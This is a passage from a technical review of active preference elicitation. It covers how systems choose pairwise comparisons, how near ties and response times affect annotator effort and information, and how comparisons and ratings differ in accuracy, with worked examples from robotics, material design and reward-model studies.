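Ge and colleagues handle mistaken answers by repeating each question and taking the majority answer, but a binary search soon reaches near ties, where a reliable majority takes many repetitions. In the five-weight example, if answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the largest possible difference in utility is 1, a question at the edge of the permitted error gets the right answer only 50.1% of the time. Their proof then uses millions of repetitions. The method shows that learning is possible, but it isn't a practical way to question people.

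Noise in people's answers can also help a system that doesn't choose its questions. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the share of people who choose the better option shows how much better it is. For example, a robot that is at least as good as another in every respect might win 60% of the time when it is slightly faster and 70% when it leaves slightly more clearance, which shows that clearance matters more. Ge and colleagues explain that random questions can then recover the weights efficiently, as long as the pairs differ in enough ways. The advantage of choosing questions therefore depends heavily on how much the system can safely assume about annotators' mistakes.

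### Finding the best option instead of learning everything

All the rules so far are designed to learn the weights or the whole utility function, but many users only want one good result. Once it is clear that a user dislikes fast approaches, asking which of two fast approaches they dislike more does little to help find that result.

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh (2007), in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, built a tool for artists who know how a surface should look but not which settings of shininess and reflectance will produce it. The artist sees two images of a sphere and picks the better one. The system uses a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar settings have similar utilities, to estimate the utility of every setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. One image is usually the best found so far, and the other is the one with the highest expected improvement:

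expected improvement = (μ − m) × Φ(d) + s × φ(d), with d = (μ − m) / s

Here μ is the candidate's estimated utility, s is the standard deviation of that estimate, and m is the highest estimate so far. Φ is the bell-curve function from Thurstone's model and φ is the height of the curve. The result is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero. If the current best has an estimated utility of 5:

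| Candidate | Estimated utility | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost a copy of the current best | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar but promising | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar and probably bad | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

A rule that considered only uncertainty would treat the two unfamiliar candidates alike.

Brochu and colleagues tested the tool with five people. In each trial the system picked one of 38 real materials as a target, and the participant had to reach it by repeatedly choosing whichever image looked more like it. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the new image, with 50 trials each:

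| Rule for the new image | Average number of choices | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 8.56 | 5.23 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 17.87 | 8.60 |
| Random, spread evenly over the settings | 18.40 | 7.87 |

Expected improvement more than halved the number of choices. Choosing the most uncertain image barely helped, since going through the 38 images in random order, with one new image per choice, would also take about 18.5 choices on average. Brochu and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty rule kept picking extreme settings, which reveal little about the rest. The participants could see the target throughout, so they probably answered more consistently than an artist would with only a vague idea of the desired result.

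In simulations with two settings, expected improvement did better after 20 questions than the uncertainty rule did after 50. But with six settings, neither rule came close to the best combination within 50 questions, the most the researchers thought a real user would accept.

*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simulation of 20 buyers choosing the parts of a computer. It measured regret, the percentage by which the recommended computer's utility fell short of the best possible utility. After 100 questions, average regret was 8.0% when the system chose computers to compare by uncertainty alone, 2.7% by estimated quality alone, and 2.2% by both. A system meant to make a good recommendation should therefore spend most of its questions on good candidates, but the resulting model may predict preferences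 badly among the options it ignored.

### Choosing a pair or constructing one

A system can pick its question from a pool of existing pairs or construct the options itself (query synthesis). Even 1,000 items form 499,500 pairs. With 1,000 sampled sets of weights and four features, calculating the information gain of every pair takes on the order of two billion operations per question.

Canal and colleagues found an approximation that takes much less computation. The system looks for pairs where the line dividing users who prefer A from users who prefer B passes through the average of the current belief and cuts across the direction in which the belief is most spread out. It calculates the average and the spread once per question instead of going through all the samples for every pair. In the example, this takes about 250 times fewer operations, and in the food simulations it was about as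 accurate as information gain.

Query synthesis avoids the search altogether. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) calculate the ideal pair directly:

1. The system puts the midpoint between the two options at its current estimate of the user's ideal point.
2. It moves the options apart in the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain.
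3. It searches for the best distance between them.

The distance matters because their model assumes that people answer unreliably both when two options are almost identical and when they are so different that there is little basis for comparison. A moderate distance is therefore best. In simulations, questions constructed this way led to lower errors than questions chosen from a pool. When the researchers tuned the controller of a simulated mobile robot, synthesis was the most accurate method in every test, sometimes tied with the pool method.

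Synthesis suits speeds, vibrations and other settings that a machine can produce on demand. When the options already exist, as photographs do, the system has to find a real pair that resembles the ideal one. If it replaces each ideal item separately with its closest match, the two replacements may differ from each other in a different direction than the ideal items do. With ten features, a method based on close matches worked well with 500 items but stopped improving early with only 100. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore match whole pairs, then calculate the information gain for the most promising ones. Synthesized options can also be hard to interpret, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge.

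When a system scores the options in a pool one by one, the two highest-scoring options are often nearly the same, so comparing them provides little information. When Defresne and colleagues simulated the planning of delivery routes, 98.3% of the pairs chosen this way were similar routes, and average regret was 13.5%. They then sorted the routes into five groups and took the two options from different groups, which reduced average regret to 0.5%. A system that calculates information gain for each pair doesn't need this fix, because pairs of near-identical options score close to zero.

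### Waiting for the next question

Annotators have to wait while the system calculates, and waiting adds to annotator burden. Suppose careful selection reduces the number of questions from N to n. If an answer takes t seconds and choosing a question takes c seconds, the session becomes shorter only if

c < t × (N/n − 1)

If selecting comparisons halves the number of questions but delays each one by as long as the user takes to answer it, the user saves no time. The game-controller users took about 19 seconds per comparison, so a delay of several seconds could be worthwhile in that task, but it probably wouldn't be for someone who compares search results in three seconds.

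Delays can be much longer than that. Defresne and colleagues timed an older method that solves a new planning problem for each option it shows. Choosing a question about routes took 0.24 seconds with 10 stops and 52 seconds with 20. With 100 stops, the method hadn't finished after five minutes. A session of 40 questions about 20-stop routes would include 35 minutes of waiting. Their own method generates 10,000 routes before the session, which took up to 20 minutes but didn't keep anyone waiting. Choosing a question from those routes took 0.05 seconds, even with 100 stops.

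Another solution is to choose several questions at once. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, a 2018 robotics paper, describes how batches reduce the total time needed to learn the weights but increase the number of questions. In a batch of ten, the system chooses the tenth question without knowing the answers to the first nine.

The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be nearly the same, so asking all ten wastes most of them. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes several ways to keep a batch varied. One groups similar questions and takes a representative from each group. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly compares two questions and drops the less informative one. The method that learned best uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives higher probability to sets of questions that are individually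 informative and unlike one another. D-optimal design offers a shortcut. The expected reduction in uncertainty doesn't depend on which option the annotator picks, so the system can update Σ as if it had already received an answer and then choose the next question.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* reports that generating questions in batches of ten greatly reduced the time needed for each one. It also reports that the one-at-a-time method learned poorly in two of the simulated tasks, even though it could use every answer immediately. That method may have done worse because it searched for new robot movements each time and ended up with poor ones, while the batch methods picked from a prepared set.

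A system could also prepare the next question while the annotator is thinking. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the system can prepare a question for each and discard the unused one.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Every selection rule calculates how useful an answer would be, assuming the system's model is correct. If the model is wrong, the system may choose the questions where the model is most misleading.

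The choice model is one source of error. For the revealing question, it gives each kind of user a 95% probability of answering as predicted. If real users do so only 60% of the time, the true information gain is 0.03 bits instead of 0.71. The system still assigns 95% probability to one hypothesis after a single answer, and that hypothesis is wrong 40% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only as well as its model of the user.

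The model also affects which pairs the system picks. As Nadagouda and colleagues point out, a common version of the ideal point model assumes that people answer more reliably when the options are further apart, so the system favours pairs of very different options. If people find such pairs hard to compare, the system will keep choosing hard questions that the model wrongly treats as easy, and will do so more often than random selection would.

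Canal and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong noise model by generating answers with bell-curve noise while the system assumed logistic noise. Every method became less accurate, but their ranking stayed the same. The two curves are very similar, so this result is only partly reassuring. It is little evidence of how the methods would handle users who get tired, change their minds or judge each pair by a different feature.

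Choosing comparisons carefully can't correct errors caused by missing features. If faster robots are also louder and the user dislikes the noise, a system that models only speed will learn that the user prefers slow robots. This predicts the user's choices well until someone builds a fast, quiet robot. The selection method gives no priority to comparisons that would reveal the error, because the system's measure of uncertainty doesn't include noise. Bergström and colleagues' separate adjustment for each photograph is one remedy, though it takes more answers to learn.

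Poor starting probabilities can also delay learning. If the system gives the correct weights a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it. A very low probability is less serious but affects which questions the system chooses. Suppose H1 is true but the system gives it a probability of only 1%. Two answers to the revealing question would usually raise this to 78%. But because the system already gives one answer a high probability, it calculates an information gain of only 0.04 bits for that question and may ask many others first.

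Starting assumptions matter most when there are few answers, which is when active selection is supposed to help. Brochu and colleagues first tried to learn from the answers how quickly utility changes from one setting to the next, but they had too little data, so they chose the values by judgement. A system can start with data from earlier users instead, but its predictions may then be wrong for someone with unusual tastes. Including a few random pairs makes each session somewhat less efficient but can reveal errors in the system's predictions.

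## When the chosen comparison is hard to answer

Rules that select comparisons with unpredictable answers, such as uncertainty sampling and volume removal, tend to pick near ties. People are slower and less accurate on near ties, so an annotator could answer fewer questions and still do more work.

### How long a close choice takes

The drift-diffusion model, which comes from psychology, describes a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version:

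1. The annotator takes in the two options. This non-decision time doesn't depend on which option they prefer.
2. Evidence starts at zero and builds up at an average rate of u, the gap between the two utilities, with random ups and downs along the way.
3. The annotator picks A as soon as the evidence reaches a, or B as soon as it reaches −a.

The barrier, a, represents caution. An annotator with a high barrier waits for more evidence, so their answers are slower but more consistent. The model gives two formulas:

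P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

mean decision time = (a / u) × tanh(au), or a² when u = 0

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap multiplied by 2a.

With a barrier of 1, an annotator takes 1 unit of time on average to decide between tied options, and picks each one half the time. With a gap of 1 between the options, the average falls to 0.76 units and the annotator picks the better option 88% of the time. With a gap of 2, the average falls to 0.48 units and the annotator picks the better option 98% of the time.

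Li and colleagues fitted the model to data from 31 people who had compared snacks with a reference snack. The average barrier was 1.1, and the average non-decision time was 0.37 seconds. With those values, a perfect tie would take about 1.6 seconds in total, and a choice with a gap of 2 would take about 0.9 seconds.

### Slow answers can still be worth having

Annotators take longer to answer near ties, but each answer reveals more about the size of the gap between the options. When one option nearly always wins, the results look much the same whether the annotator's preference is strong or very strong. Fisher information measures how precisely the answers can pin down the gap, and doubling it per answer halves the number of answers needed for the same precision. In this model, one choice provides Fisher information of a² × (1 − tanh²(au)).

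| Gap in utility | Chance of picking the better option | Mean decision time | Information about the gap | Information per unit of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The last column equals 2au / sinh(2au), which is highest at a perfect tie for any barrier. In Li and colleagues' model, slowness alone doesn't reduce how much a system learns per unit of time, although they warn that slow answers may do so. Reading time strengthens the case for near ties, because the annotator must read both options in any comparison. If reading takes 3 units, the information per unit of total time is 0.25 for a tie, 0.11 for a gap of 1 and 0.02 for a gap of 2.

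One objection to asking about near ties is that this calculation measures information about the gap, which isn't the same as information about the user's weights. Suppose a metre of clearance is worth exactly four seconds to a user. Choosing between one metre and four seconds is then a tie, as is choosing between ten centimetres and 0.4 seconds. Both take equally long to answer in the model, but the smaller trade-off provides only a hundredth as much information about the value of a metre, because the information depends on the square of the difference between the options. A near tie is therefore worth asking about when its options differ a lot.

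The system also has to find the near ties without knowing the user's preferences. Li and colleagues simulated a rule that favours near ties. The rule helped when it used the simulated user's true preferences and ignored answering time, as long as those preferences weren't too strong. It did worse than weighting all comparisons equally when it had to rely on its own estimates and each session had a time limit. They attribute this to both the unknown preferences and the slower answers. Given the table, the unknown preferences are probably the bigger problem.

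Mistakes that the model doesn't account for can matter too. Ordinary carelessness removes a smaller share of the information from near ties than from comparisons with wider gaps. If the annotator answers 10% of questions at random, the information from a comparison falls by 19% for a perfect tie and by 77% for a gap of 2. An annotator who can't perceive small gaps at all does more damage, because their answers are guesses over a whole range of gaps and give no information about where in that range the true gap lies.

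Finally, the time a comparison takes may understate the effort it requires. According to the figures in the table, a tie is a better use of effort than a comparison with a gap of 1 unless the tie is more than 2.4 times as tiring. None of these studies measured that ratio.

### Do people find the better-chosen questions easier?

Choosing questions by information gain should avoid ones people can't answer. Bıyık and colleagues compared this rule with volume removal in their user study of simulated driving and tossing. They also ran the comparison with 12 people who watched a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features that mattered to them, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered the questions in random order, without knowing which rule had chosen each one.

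After every question, participants rated from 1 to 7 how easy it had been to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, which information gain largely avoided. This difference was significant in the two simulated tasks. Participants also significantly preferred the movement learned through information gain in those two tasks. The researchers didn't test this preference with the robot arm.

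Volume removal is a weak baseline on this measure, since its highest-scoring question offers the same option twice. The participants didn't answer any randomly chosen questions, so the study doesn't show that choosing questions by information gain makes them easier to answer than choosing them at random.

Choosing questions by information gain also leads to near ties eventually. Suppose a metre of clearance is worth either 2 or 8 seconds to the user, and each second is worth half a unit of utility. Asking whether the user would give up a metre to save five seconds has an information gain of 0.31 bits, and the user gives the expected answer 82% of the time. Once the possibilities have narrowed to 4.9 and 5.1 seconds, the same question still separates them best, but it is now a near tie. The user gives the expected answer only 51% of the time, and the gain is less than 0.001 bits. This fits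 the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, in which using information gain reduced wrong answers mainly early on.

### Predicting which pairs people can judge

Another approach is to learn from the questions people couldn't answer. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) taught a four-legged robot to walk in a way that suits its user. They point out that two gaits can look quite different and still be hard to compare, because they are equally good or equally bad. Their system records which pairs the user couldn't judge, trains a second model to predict such pairs, and then favours pairs the user can probably judge. It also trains a new gait from scratch after each round of questions, which makes the gaits more varied.

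The system needed fewer questions than earlier methods, and it was the only one that consistently learned to walk as the user wanted when gaits were harder to judge. But it also rewards the robot for walking in ways that people can easily tell apart. In the experiments, this made up 60% of the training reward, and the user's learned preferences made up the other 40%. The robot could therefore learn a distinctive gait instead of the one the user likes best.

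A useful question must be informative as well as easy to answer. Everyone can choose between a robot that walks and one that falls over, but the answer reveals nothing about an individual user. *CLARIFY* (2025) describes a method that considers both ease and informativeness. It uses earlier answers to estimate which pairs people can clearly distinguish, increases the share of such pairs among the candidates, and then asks about the candidates on which its predictions disagree most.

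Nadagouda and colleagues build ease into the choice model itself. In their model, the user has an ideal point, and judgements become noisier for options further from it. If d(A) is the squared distance from the ideal to A, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (d(B) − d(A)) / (σ₀ × √(d(A)² + d(B)²))

where σ₀ sets the overall level of noise. Suppose a user's ideal speed for a robot is 6 metres per second and σ₀ is 0.5. The three comparisons below all have a midpoint of 5, so the user should prefer the faster option each time:

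| Speeds compared | Chance of picking the faster one |
|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 63% |
| 4 and 6 | 88% |
| 0 and 10 | 73% |

In the more common version of the model, the choice between 0 and 10 would be the easiest. People plausibly find such different options hard to compare, but Nadagouda and colleagues tested how well the model learns, mostly in simulation, and didn't measure how reliably people answer such questions.

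The formula also does little to prevent near ties close to the user's ideal. For a user whose ideal speed is 5.1, it predicts 88% correct answers when comparing 4.9 with 5.1, because it sets the noise for the ideal option to zero. Real users would probably find those two speeds just as hard to tell apart whatever their ideal was.

### Making a question easier to answer

A comparison can be hard because too many things differ at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a robot that tells the user which feature to focus on. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people usually attend to some features and neglect others. For example, someone might show it how to carry a mug without paying attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot then explains that it is unsure about that distance and asks the user to focus on it. The system interprets the answer as if the other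 features didn't exist.

In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the estimated weights, as did separately starting the robot with no assumptions about the neglected features. The two changes worked better together than either did alone. The method relies on users following the instruction. If someone picks a movement because it keeps the mug upright, the system will wrongly treat the choice as evidence about distance.

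Offering an "about equal" answer is a simpler remedy. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a parameter δ, the smallest difference the user can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (u(A) − u(B))))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) has the same form as P(A), with the options swapped. When δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. With δ at 1, the value the researchers used in their simulations, the probabilities are:

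| u(A) − u(B) | Picks A | Picks B | "About equal" | Picks B in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 46% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

Offering the extra answer more than halves the mistakes at gaps of 1 and 2, but annotators then often choose no winner. Those answers are still useful because they show that the two utilities are close. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded them, the simulated system learned more slowly in three of four tasks.

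Bıyık and colleagues tested whether the extra parameter causes problems by giving each simulated user a different δ, between 0 and 2, and having the system learn it along with the weights. The tie option still did better than forced choices, though not as well as when the system knew δ. But these simulated users chose the tie option exactly as the model predicts. A tired person may choose it to avoid thinking, and the study with real people used only forced choices.

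### Counting the cost and knowing when to stop

A system can also count the cost of each question directly. Bıyık and colleagues subtract it from the information gain:

net value = information gain − cost

The cost of a question can depend on how long it takes to answer, how hard it is to interpret, or how many similar questions the user has already seen. It has to be in bits, so someone must decide how much information justifies a second of the user's time. If the rate is 0.01 bits per second, a ten-second question has a cost of 0.1 bits. In the clearance example, the early question is then worth 0.31 − 0.1 = 0.21 bits, and the late one is worth about −0.1 bits.

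The system should stop when even the best available question has a negative value, meaning that the effort of answering it outweighs the information it is expected to provide. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking a series of such questions isn't worthwhile either. Answers partly repeat one another, so a series never provides more expected information than the sum of what each question would provide on its own. The proof assumes that questions don't become easier to answer later. The rule therefore still holds if fatigue makes questions harder, but it might fail if practice makes them easier.

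The researchers tested the rule with a cost that favours questions in which one feature differs much more than the others, which they considered easier to interpret. They set the general level of the cost by finding when the estimates for each of 100 simulated users stopped improving. With 100 new simulated users, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus cost was highest. Setting the cost this way requires knowing the users' true weights, so a system for real people would need another method. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so a large enough reduction in cost for simple questions would outweigh any difference in information.

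Subtracting a penalty for effort from the information gained suits a system that can stop at any time. If the session has a fixed length, such as ten minutes, dividing information by time may make more sense. A ten-second question worth 0.3 bits has a higher net value than a one-second question worth 0.05 bits, but ten different one-second questions could provide up to 0.5 bits in the same time.

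### Using response time as data

Slow answers may be a burden, but their slowness is also informative, and recording it takes no effort from the annotator. In the drift-diffusion model, a quick choice suggests a large gap. If the system records a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

u / a = average choice / average decision time

Suppose a user with a barrier of 1 picks A over B in all 20 answers, averaging 0.5 units of time per answer, and picks C over D in all 20, averaging 0.25. Based on choices alone, the best-fitting gap is infinite for both pairs, so we can't tell which preference is stronger. With decision times, the estimated gaps are 1/0.5 = 2 for A over B and 1/0.25 = 4 for C over D.

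*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) calculates how much response times help. For one comparison repeated many times with a barrier of 1, the paper's formula gives information about the gap equal to the mean decision time. This is 1 for a tie, 0.76 for a gap of 1 and 0.48 for a gap of 2. At a gap of 2, the choice alone provides only 0.07. At a gap of 5, a system that ignores response times needs about 1,100 times as many answers as one that uses them to reach the same precision.

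Dividing by the decision time gives 1 for every gap, so near ties no longer have an advantage per unit of time. The system can ask easy questions and still learn how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* makes a related point about systems that adapt to a new person from a few examples.

 The 2026 paper proves that choices alone can't always reveal a new person's preferences, and shows that choices combined with response times can.

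Li and colleagues tested the idea on data from 112 people in three experiments, two on snacks and one on gambles with food as the prize. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person, used it to simulate that person's answers, and gave the system a limited number of seconds to find the person's favourite option. The system consistently made fewer errors using both choices and response times than using choices alone. Including the non-decision time by mistake made little difference. But the simulated answers followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the test couldn't show what happens when real people depart from it.

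A single response time is also very noisy. With a barrier of 1, the decision time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82 for a tie, compared with 0.48 and 0.32 for a gap of 2. Many ties therefore take less time than many clear choices. Sawarni and colleagues partly address this by first estimating utilities from the choices, then using the times to correct those estimates in a way that limits the effect of errors in the predicted times.

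Real annotators' times can be even less useful. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, so that a naturally slow reader isn't mistaken for an undecided one. With simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to perform equally well. On MultiPref, a set of comparisons of chatbot replies by 227 crowd workers, real response times didn't help. Agreement between annotators was a better guide to preference strength, and using it improved the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points.

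The MultiPref workers also had to explain their choices and judge several separate qualities, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work hid the link between response time and preference. Differences in reading time probably hid it too. Two 200-word replies take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a 10% change in reading speed adds or removes about ten seconds. In the snack data, response times for ties and clear choices differed by less than one second. Response time is therefore most promising for options that people can take in at a glance, as long as they are paying attention.

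### Comparing vibrations by feel

The game-controller study by Zhang and colleagues applied some of these ideas with 13 participants. Its system chose comparisons by information gain and asked participants how sure they were of each answer, instead of inferring this from their response times. The model assigns each confidence level an amount of noise, from 9.0 for "very unsure" to 0.01 for "very sure". If one vibration's utility is higher by 1, the model gives a very unsure participant about a 54% chance of picking it, and a participant in the middle of the confidence scale about 72%. It treats a very sure answer as almost certainly correct, so a confident mistake can badly distort the estimate of the participant's preferences.

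The system receives confidence ratings only after the participant has answered, so they don't help it avoid hard questions. When choosing a pair, it assumes the same level of noise for every comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why searching for the single best vibration can lead to near ties. The search concentrates on settings close to the current favourite, and people may be unable to feel the difference between them. The researchers suggest first using information gain to learn the user's preferences broadly and find the settings that feel alike, then searching for the best vibration.

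Participants' times for the 40 comparisons varied, with a standard deviation of 189 seconds around the average of 763. Their NASA-TLX scores, out of 20, were:

| Source of workload | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 7.69 | 6.49 |
| Mental demand | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Time pressure | 3.00 | 3.39 |
| Physical demand | 2.54 | 2.82 |
| Performance (low means successful) | 2.23 | 2.98 |
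| Frustration | 1.62 | 2.18 |

Effort and mental demand were highest. The researchers attribute this to the attention needed to distinguish subtle vibrations. Effort also varied widely, which suggests that some participants found the task much harder than average.

Each participant then made four more comparisons, and the learned models correctly predicted 92.3% of these choices. The comparisons were fairly easy by design, and included one between the vibrations with the highest and lowest predicted utility and another between two vibrations with very different settings and predicted utilities. The result shows that the system learned participants' broad preferences, but not that it could predict their choices in near ties.

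Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because they expected ratings to drift and to tire people over a long session, but they had no ratings condition, so they couldn't test this.

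## How the answer format affects the accuracy of the learned preference model

Comparisons are often quicker than ratings and less affected by how people use a scale, but each comparison provides at most one bit of information. Anyone designing a system to learn accurate utilities has to weigh the lower noise of comparisons against the greater detail of ratings.

### With the same number of answers

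In 2014, Shah and colleagues compared ratings and comparisons by their minimax error, the error of the best estimation method when the true utilities are as hard to estimate as possible. They assumed Gaussian noise and many answers, spread evenly over the items for ratings or over the pairs for comparisons.

If R is the variance of the noise in a rating, the average squared error per item is

d × R / n

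For example, 200 ratings spread evenly over 10 images give each image 20. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, its variance R is 100 and the squared error is 100/20 = 5, so a typical estimate is off by about 2.2 points.

For comparisons, the researchers could only prove that the error lies within a range. If C is the variance of the noise in a comparison,

0.0008 × κ × d × C / n ≤ error ≤ (5 / κ²) × d × C / n

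where κ = Φ(2B/√C) × (1 − Φ(2B/√C)), and B is the furthest that any utility can be from the average. κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the possible gaps between utilities grow.

In both formats, doubling the number of items doubles the error and doubling the number of answers halves it. The better format therefore depends on the noise in each answer, not the size of the project. This is consistent with the finding that sorting becomes slower than rating as a set grows, because fully ordering a larger set requires finer distinctions. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in each format before choosing one, using a small pilot with items whose true values are known.

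The bounds are too far apart to show which format is more accurate in close cases. The upper bound is 6,250/κ³ times the lower one, a factor of at least 400,000. If B equals the standard deviation of the comparison noise, the bounds guarantee that comparisons are more accurate only when that standard deviation is about a hundredth of the one for ratings. They guarantee that ratings are more accurate only when rating noise is less than 1/200 of comparison noise. Almost any real task falls between these extremes. Shah and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants.

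When all the utilities are close together relative to the noise, the error can be calculated more precisely. With many items, it is about 0.79 × d × C / n for comparisons. Suppose annotators form the same impressions in both formats, and r is again Thurstone's correlation between the errors in side-by-side impressions. The error for comparisons is then 1.57 × (1 − r) times the error for ratings. It is 57% higher when r is 0, equal when r is 0.36, and 84% lower when r is 0.9. Any extra noise from turning an impression into a number would increase the error for ratings.

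### With the same annotator time

Quicker answers let annotators give more of them in a fixed amount of time, so the error is proportional to the noise variance multiplied by the seconds per answer. A comparison that takes half as long as a rating can therefore have twice the noise variance and result in the same error.

In the example with close utilities, comparisons that take half as long as ratings are the better choice even if r is 0. If they take twice as long, which is plausible when annotators must read two long replies instead of one, they are better only if r is above 0.68.

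### What the crowd data showed

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three of their seven crowd tasks. They picked five workers at random from each format, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices and the rating model to the scores, and put the estimates on a scale from −1 to 1. They repeated this 100 times for each task. The rank correlation in the table is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

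| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Estimating distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Identifying piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Ratings had a slightly lower squared error for spelling mistakes, but the difference is well within the margins of error in the 2015 paper. The margins for piano notes also overlap, so only in the distance task is there a clear difference between the two formats on this measure. Comparisons produced a better order than ratings in all three tasks.

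The distance result needs some caution. The 2014 paper reports that scores put pairs of distances in the wrong order 46% of the time, but the 2015 paper reports 20%. In the revised figures, ratings had a lower error rate than comparisons for product taglines (42% against 44%), so comparisons had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks instead of all of them. Yet the fitted results in the table are the same in both papers. A rank correlation of 0.085 means that the combined scores of five workers ordered only about 54% of pairs correctly. That is hard to reconcile with individual workers ordering 80% correctly, even though the 80% covers only consecutive questions.

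The test used equal numbers of workers for each format, but the two groups may not have given equal numbers of answers. According to the 2015 figures, workers who compared items took 49% to 60% as long as those who rated them. If error falls in proportion to time spent, comparisons would have had the lower squared error in all three tasks for the same annotator time. However, some errors don't shrink with more answers, such as those caused by a shared false belief about where a city is.

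The accuracy of comparisons also depends on which pairs annotators see. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, mistakes add up along the chain. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case total squared error then grows at least with the cube of the number of items. This error grows only with the square if comparisons cover all pairs evenly, or if annotators compare one item with each of the others. In crowd tests of five ways to choose pairs, covering all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest.

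### What comparisons lose

Once annotators almost always choose one option over another, further comparisons add little information about the size of the difference in utility. This is why κ appears in the bounds, and why the worst-case error for comparisons is infinite if the utilities are unbounded. A rating is equally precise however far apart the options are, as long as both fit on the scale.

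Comparisons also can't show where acceptable options end and unacceptable ones begin. Annotators for language models usually compare replies to the same prompt, so the utilities for each prompt include an unknown constant specific to that prompt. These constants don't affect a developer's choice between models, because both models answer the same prompts and the constants cancel out.

Yes-or-no questions can supply the missing boundary. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites an earlier system whose annotators reached about 89% agreement by answering checklists of such questions, but notes that the resulting scores are too coarse to rank videos finely.

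If quality has only two levels, comparisons waste effort. When both levels are equally common, half of randomly chosen pairs contain two good items or two bad ones, and annotators can't pick a meaningful winner in those pairs. In *Comparative Separation*, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) studied this in tests of whether a classifier treats two groups fairly. They needed about twice as many comparisons as labels to detect unfairness equally reliably, so comparisons save time in such a test only if each takes less than about half as long as a label.

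### The case for measuring strength

Recent work on language models has paid the most attention to the loss of preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best model from choices alone. Suppose model A gives the better reply to one prompt and model B to another. Two developers agree on which reply is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Any method that uses only their choices will select the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the wrong model.

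In the paper's example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, worth 100 units of utility, while model B has slightly better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but model A is far more useful.

The proof assumes that people always choose the reply they prefer. When they don't, the Bradley–Terry model can use their inconsistent answers to estimate how strong their preferences are. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would reject an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone would reject dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat these preferences as equally strong. They also point out that most data sets contain only one comparison of any two replies. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but that doesn't help if people's choices are equally consistent for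 trivial and serious mistakes.

The researchers therefore asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, and collected over 25,000 answers. This is still a comparison, but the answer includes an amount. The values varied widely. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper explanation of data structures had a value of 6.34, while replacing one adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one had a value of 0.13. Labellers estimated that naming an amount made each answer take 6% to 10% longer.

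In one experiment, labellers judged a pair of replies to each of three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those three prompts. Training on how strongly labellers preferred one reply to the other selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. This is the most direct evidence that recording preference strength helps, though few real models differ on only three prompts.

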